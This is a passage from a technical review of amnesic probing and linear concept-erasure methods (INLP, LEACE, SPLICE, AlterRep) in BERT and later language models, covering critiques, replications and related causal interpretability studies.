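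### A limit on every linear eraser

LEACE and mean projection train no probe, so Kumar and colleagues' conjecture does not strictly apply to them. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also proves that when a binary task and a binary concept are correlated, no edit can hide the concept from linear classifiers overall, hide it among examples with the same task label, and still keep a linear signal for the task. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the concept remained detectable among images with the same task label after LEACE, for all four image models.

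The paper proposes a variant, TC-LEACE, that erases only the differences in the concept among examples with the same task label. In the worked example, it turns (t, c) into (t, 0.6t). The clean classifier keeps its accuracy and confidence, although a probe can still predict c from t 80% of the time.

TC-LEACE would pass the clean-classifier test here, which arguably makes it the better edit for finding out what a model uses. But it would be hard to apply to BERT, where the task label is the word itself. A word usually determines its part of speech ("the" is a determiner), so little would be left to erase.

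### How Elazar's co-authors responded

In later papers written without Elazar, his co-authors have largely accepted the criticism. *LEACE*, which Ravfogel co-wrote, cites Kumar and colleagues on the "collateral damage" that INLP does to useful information, and presents its own method as the remedy.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, also cite the 2022 critique, and propose SPLICE, a method that achieves linear guarding without changing the covariance between the representation and a chosen task label. They tested it on Llama models by erasing gender stereotypes about professions while trying to keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3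 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, the figure fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and 13.4 with SPLICE.

SPLICE therefore protects factual gender better than LEACE, but it still changes how the model uses factual gender. In the worked example, SPLICE would leave a constant multiple of t − 0.6c, whose size would still depend on c. Protecting everything that correlates with the task might also hide cases where the model does use the concept.

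Two of Elazar's co-authors found a separate problem that can make amnesic probing miss a concept the model uses. The 2020 and 2021 papers had implied that a linear word-prediction layer cannot recover a linearly erased concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, call this a "key flaw". The score for each word is a linear function of the representation, but picking the highest of many scores is not. Suppose one value of the concept occupies two opposite quadrants of a plane, and the other occupies the remaining two. No straight line separates the values, but a classifier with one label per quadrant reveals the concept exactly.

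The three researchers used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then trained classifiers to leak as much gender information as possible through their predicted labels. With four to eight labels, the classifiers leaked almost all of it. With only two labels, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less, and the researchers proved a limit on how much a simplified kind of two-label classifier can leak. BERT chooses among thousands of words, so unchanged accuracy after a linear erasure does not prove that it ignored the concept. This weakens the 2021 finding that BERT's last layer does not use phrase boundaries.

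### The experiments on BERT, repeated

Two groups have repeated parts of Elazar's experiment with newer erasers. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech labels from one layer of BERT at a time, with the words visible in the input, and measured the effect on BERT's word predictions. LEACE reduced the rank of the representations by 17. INLP reduced it by 360 over 20 rounds, but a probe could still predict part of speech better than a constant guess.

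LEACE erasures up to layer 8 changed accuracy and loss only slightly, and the largest effect was at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6, but Belrose and colleagues think this result means little because INLP had removed so many dimensions.

Elazar and colleagues had also found the peak at layer 11 in 2021, even though they used INLP. Their layer-by-layer figures subtract the damage from removing as many random directions as INLP removed. The 2023 comparison removes only 18 random directions, far fewer than INLP did. This difference may explain why INLP agreed with LEACE in one study and not in the other. If so, the random-direction control was useful in the original experiment.

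Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the last-layer experiment for dependency labels and both versions of part of speech. The table shows word-prediction accuracy in the unmasked setting, as percentages. The figures in parentheses show accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any erasure was 94.12%.

| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
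|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

For two of the three concepts, random removal hurt performance more than INLP did, so by Elazar's rule INLP gave no evidence that BERT used them. For fine part of speech, this contradicts the 2021 result, in which random removal left accuracy at 56.47%. The number of rounds INLP needs depends partly on random initialization, and this time it removed 765 of the 768 dimensions, compared with 585 in 2021.

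Mean projection and LEACE removed at most one direction per label. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so the effects of erasing the concepts are much easier to see. The pattern was the same in the masked setting, where LEACE lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 48.20% for dependency labels, 37.60% for fine part of speech and 50.44% for coarse part of speech, while random removal left it above 56.5% each time.

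Mean projection lowered accuracy more than LEACE in all six comparisons, although both methods aim to remove the same linear information. The difference, up to about seven points, is probably due to mean projection damaging other information as well. The difference also gives a rough idea of how much a result can depend on the choice between two good erasers.

In the unmasked setting, accuracy on the selectivity control was between 96.5% and 97% for all three concepts after either newer method, compared with 87.06% for dependency labels after INLP. The newer methods' figures are higher than the original 94.12%, probably because the extra labels and training add a few points, as they did in 2021.

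The published results come from single runs. The researchers did repeat some of them, notably for INLP, and got similar numbers.

### Which findings from 2021 hold up

Evidence still supports the claim that dependency labels and part of speech matter for BERT's word prediction, and the evidence for dependency labels is better than it was in 2021. The peak at layer 11 for coarse part of speech also still holds, at least when the words are visible.

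The finding that part of speech matters most for function words partly holds. After LEACE, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners and 60 on conjunctions, while accuracy on nouns and verbs hardly changed. But accuracy on particles, which had fallen by 78 points in 2021, did not fall, and accuracy on prepositions rose slightly. Some of these categories seem to contain very few words, since their accuracies change in steps as large as 20 or 50 points.

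The performance drops reported with INLP in 2021 are much smaller with LEACE. Erasing dependency labels reduced performance by 87 points with INLP, but reduces it by 7 with LEACE. The drop shrinks from 82 points to 23 for fine part of speech, and from 32 to 4 for coarse part of speech. Even after subtracting the drop from the random-direction control, the 2021 figure for coarse part of speech is 28 points, about seven times the LEACE estimate.

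The LEACE figures are also inexact measures of how much the model uses a concept. They may overstate its use, because erasing part of speech also disturbs whatever correlates with it, as in the worked example, or understate it, because the word-prediction layer can still use nonlinear traces of the concept. The drop for coarse part of speech is only 4 points, so either error could matter.

The 2021 conclusion that probe accuracy does not predict importance is also in doubt, because it rests on a comparison of six effect sizes, at least three of which were badly wrong. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest named entities or phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable, even from the original authors. They expected little from those tests because INLP had given no clear results in those cases. That judgment seems too hasty for named entities, where performance in 2021 had dropped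 11 points after INLP and less than 2 after random removal.

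## Amnesic probing and the turn to causal interventions

Before Elazar and his co-authors published amnesic probing, other researchers had changed the internal vectors of language models and measured the effect on the output. The 2021 paper cites three of these projects, each of which used part of the method.

### Earlier and concurrent work

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM language model makes a verb agree with its subject when other nouns stand in between. An LSTM processes a sentence word by word and updates an internal memory. They trained probes to predict from that memory whether the verb should be singular or plural. Just after the subject, they paused the model, shifted its memory slightly so that the probes' predictions came closer to the right answer, and let it continue. The model then preferred the correct verb form in 85.4%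 of the test sentences, up from 78.1%. The gain suggests that the model uses the patterns the probes had found, since shifting a pattern it did not use would not help it choose a verb. Elazar and colleagues mention this experiment in a footnote.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, intervened on single neurons and on attention heads, which move information between words. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the language model GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% as the next word and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this rise passed through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". They called the resulting change the neuron's indirect effect. The direct effect is the change when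 the prompt contains "man" but the neuron is held at its value for "nurse". Much of the gender effect passed through relatively few components.

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) uses adversarial training to make a second copy of a model forget a concept. A causal graph, a diagram of the concepts that influence one another, guides the choice of training tasks. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) groups CausaLM with amnesic probing as methods that change the representation instead of the text, because it is hard to rewrite a text so that one concept changes and everything else stays the same.

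Giulianelli and colleagues had already intervened on a named concept in a trained model without altering its weights. Amnesic probing added a test of whether the model needs the concept, by removing it, and two controls for the damage the removal does. It also edits a whole layer at once, which Elazar and colleagues considered easier than rewriting inputs and more efficient than testing hundreds of neurons, which have too many combinations to try. CausaLM still had the advantage that its training can control for concepts that correlate with the target. Amnesic probing has no such step, and Kumar and colleagues later based their criticism on its absence.

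### Setting a concept to another value

Almost any damage to a representation can make a model worse, but researchers who change a concept's value instead of deleting the concept can predict a particular mistake. Two of Elazar's co-authors, Ravfogel and Goldberg, took this approach with Grusha Prasad and Tal Linzen in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021). They call amnesic probing the closest work to their own and thank Elazar for his comments.

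Their method, AlterRep, reuses the directions that INLP finds. For a concept with two values, it produces two edited versions of a representation h:

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

Here h_N is what remains of h after INLP, the sum runs over the directions w that INLP found, scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. Every INLP probe assigns h⁺ to one value of the concept and h⁻ to the other. With α = 0, both formulas reduce to the deletion in amnesic probing. For example, if w = (1, 0) and α = 4, the point (3, 2) moves to (12, 2) or (−12, 2), whereas deletion moves it to (0, 2).

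Ravfogel and colleagues applied AlterRep to sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", where BERT must predict "is" or "are". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". The researchers used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They used only past-tense verbs in the training sentences so that these directions would carry little information about singular and plural. They then edited the missing verb's vector so that the probes classified it as inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries, this edit should make it more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

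Editing BERT's middle layers to mark the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. The opposite edit, which marks the verb as outside the clause, lowered that probability by at most 2 points, from a starting value of only 8%. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, this edit lowered it by up to 16 points. Edits along random directions had small effects that did not fit the predictions.

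The corrected mistakes are better evidence that the model uses the information than a fall in accuracy, because general damage would be unlikely to correct them. The experiment also supports the main claim of the 2021 paper, since probes could find clause boundaries at every layer of BERT, but only the information in the middle layers affected the verb as grammar predicts. However, AlterRep shares INLP's difficulty with correlated concepts.

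### Deleting and setting compared

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared deletion with value-setting on BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the subject's number (singular or plural) determines whether the verb is "locks" or "lock". They scored each method on two qualities that Elazar and colleagues had named in their paper's discussion. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the target concept, here the number of the subject. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes another concept, here the number of the other noun. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

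The scores come from separate probes trained on unedited representations of other sentences. The table shows results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack set a value by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe.

| Method | Effect on the concept | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | sets a value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
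| FGSM | sets a value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | sets a value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | sets a value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | deletes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | deletes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP and R-LACE disturbed the other noun's number less than any other method, so their low reliability comes entirely from low completeness. AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP and scored three times as high on completeness. The gradient methods were the most reliable at layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues conclude that the worst problems critics had found in causal probing are mainly problems with deletion.

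However, the completeness score can understate how well a deletion worked. A deletion gets the maximum score only if the separate probe assigns equal probability to singular and plural. If the probe instead predicted "singular" with certainty for every erased representation, its predictions would contain no information about the subject, yet completeness would be zero. Canby and colleagues suspect that their probes respond badly to erased vectors. Every English noun is singular or plural, so a vector without grammatical number corresponds to no possible sentence, and the probes were never trained on one.

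BERT's later layers were also never trained on erased vectors, and amnesic probing does not retrain them, so they may treat an erased vector as singular when its grammatical number should be unknown. The low scores are therefore a reason to be cautious about using deletion to test whether a model uses a property, even if they are weak evidence of how much information INLP leaves behind.

The methods also differed in their effect on BERT's choice of verb. BERT had been right 98.62% of the time before the intervention, but AlterRep made it prefer the wrong form in nearly every sentence. Canby and colleagues read the larger effects of the more reliable methods as support for their measure. Part of the difference, however, follows from what the methods are designed to do, because a model with no information about number should still guess right about half the time, while a model with the wrong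 information should almost always be wrong. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE or mean projection.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the new value from a real input instead of computing it. Researchers run a model on one input and save part of its internal state. They then run it on a second input, substitute the saved part, and check whether the output moves towards what the first input produced. Vig and colleagues measure the indirect effect this way, with "man" as the first input and "nurse" as the second. Activation patching therefore has separate origins from amnesic probing.

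*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a way to combine the two approaches by copying only the part of the representation along a probe's directions. According to the survey, amnesic probing tests what happens when information is removed, whereas patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Patching requires a suitable pair of inputs, and the researcher still has to choose the layer and word position.

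### What later researchers took from the method

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, reused the whole procedure, including much of the code, to test it on a task where the correct answer depends on known concepts. Their models judge whether one sentence follows from another after a noun phrase changes. For example, "Some poodles bark" implies "Some dogs bark", but "No poodles bark" does not imply "No dogs bark". The answer depends on how the two nouns are related and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of the inference.

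Erasing these concepts had almost no effect. One version of RoBERTa answered 79.79% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy changed by 0.06 points when INLP removed the relation between the nouns, by −0.09 when it removed the type of context, and by 0.32 when it removed both. Removing the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 1.57 points, although it lowered another RoBERTa version's accuracy by 16.53.

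Rozanova and colleagues attribute the failure to INLP removing only a few directions from a large representation when a concept has two or three labels. Nonlinear traces of the concepts are another possible cause. Either explanation could also account for the 2021 study's finding that removing phrase boundaries, which had two labels, had no measurable effect. The researchers propose the reverse operation, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that the probes found. They tracked how quickly accuracy recovered as they added directions, and the results matched their expectations better than those from amnesic probing.

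In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used INLP, among other tools, to study memorization. They trained a small model on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and gave 5% of the questions a random wrong answer, which the model had to memorize. The model must first work out who Adam's mentor is to answer correctly, but it should not need to do this to recite a memorized wrong answer.

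Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from one layer at a time until a probe's accuracy fell below 10%, then put the edited state back into the model. The model became substantially worse at reciting the memorized answers, especially after erasure at layer 2. They infer that memorization builds on the steps the model uses for reasoning. Their method is essentially amnesic probing with a weaker control. The comparison they describe removes one random vector, while INLP can remove up to 20 directions per round here, one for each possible mentor, from a space of only 256 dimensions.

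*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) credits Elazar and colleagues with observing that later layers can recover an erased concept. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (May 2026), Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues cite amnesic probing as part of the shift from correlation to causation, and evaluate their own method with the measures of Canby and colleagues.

Their method, HDMI, uses no probe. To change "is" into "are", it moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" relative to "is". At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output weights. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a small Pythia model, HDMI was more reliable than earlier methods. But because HDMI targets the output word directly, it will change that word whether or not the model normally uses grammatical number to predict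 it. HDMI therefore seems better suited to controlling a model than to finding out which concepts the model uses.

In October 2026, Duan, Wu and colleagues used INLP and LEACE as baselines for unlearning in *C²U in RAG*, which studies systems that retrieve documents for a language model to read. By "unlearning" they mean keeping documents about an unwanted concept out of the search results, without changing the language model. Their own method slightly edits the search query. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over five datasets, for searches for the unwanted concept (middle column) and other searches (last column).

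| Method | Fall in searches that return an unwanted document in the top five | Change in other searches that do so |
|---|---|---|
| C²U | 4.25 | −5.65 |
| INLP | 5.70 | +11.85 |
| LEACE | 9.12 | +6.44 |

INLP and LEACE suppressed more of the searches they targeted, but they also returned unwanted documents to people looking for something else, probably because a search can neither favor nor avoid a concept when the query contains no information about it. This comparison uses only the erasure side of the research and does not test what information a model uses.

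Ben-Gurion University's research portal gives an undated count of 259 Scopus citations for the INLP paper by Ravfogel and colleagues. In their 2025 paper, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used Google Scholar to count papers since 2024 that cite the earlier work without mentioning LEACE or mean projection, and found 125 for INLP and 59 for amnesic probing. They conclude that some researchers who use INLP do not know of the better alternatives. It is unclear how many, because the counts also include papers that only mention the method.

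### Elazar's later work

Elazar went on to ask causal questions about training data. A model may name Paris as the capital of France because it has learned the fact, or because the two names often appear together. In 2022, he and his co-authors estimated how such statistics of the training data affect a model's factual predictions. Barez and colleagues cite this work as a step beyond studies that had only found correlations. They add that the strongest evidence would come from retraining the model on altered data, which researchers seldom do at realistic scale because of the cost.

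Elazar also wrote that survey, with 26 coauthors, so it gives some indication of his later view of amnesic probing. The survey holds that probing alone does not count as mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. It lists amnesic probing and activation patching as ways to test whether a model uses what a probe finds, and makes such a test one of six standards for research with probes.

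The survey is more cautious about negative results than the 2021 paper, which treated little or no effect from removing a concept as grounds for arguing that the concept is not a significant factor in the model's strategy. According to the survey, unchanged performance does not establish this, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. The survey also repeats the warning that imperfect erasure makes any change in behaviour harder to interpret.
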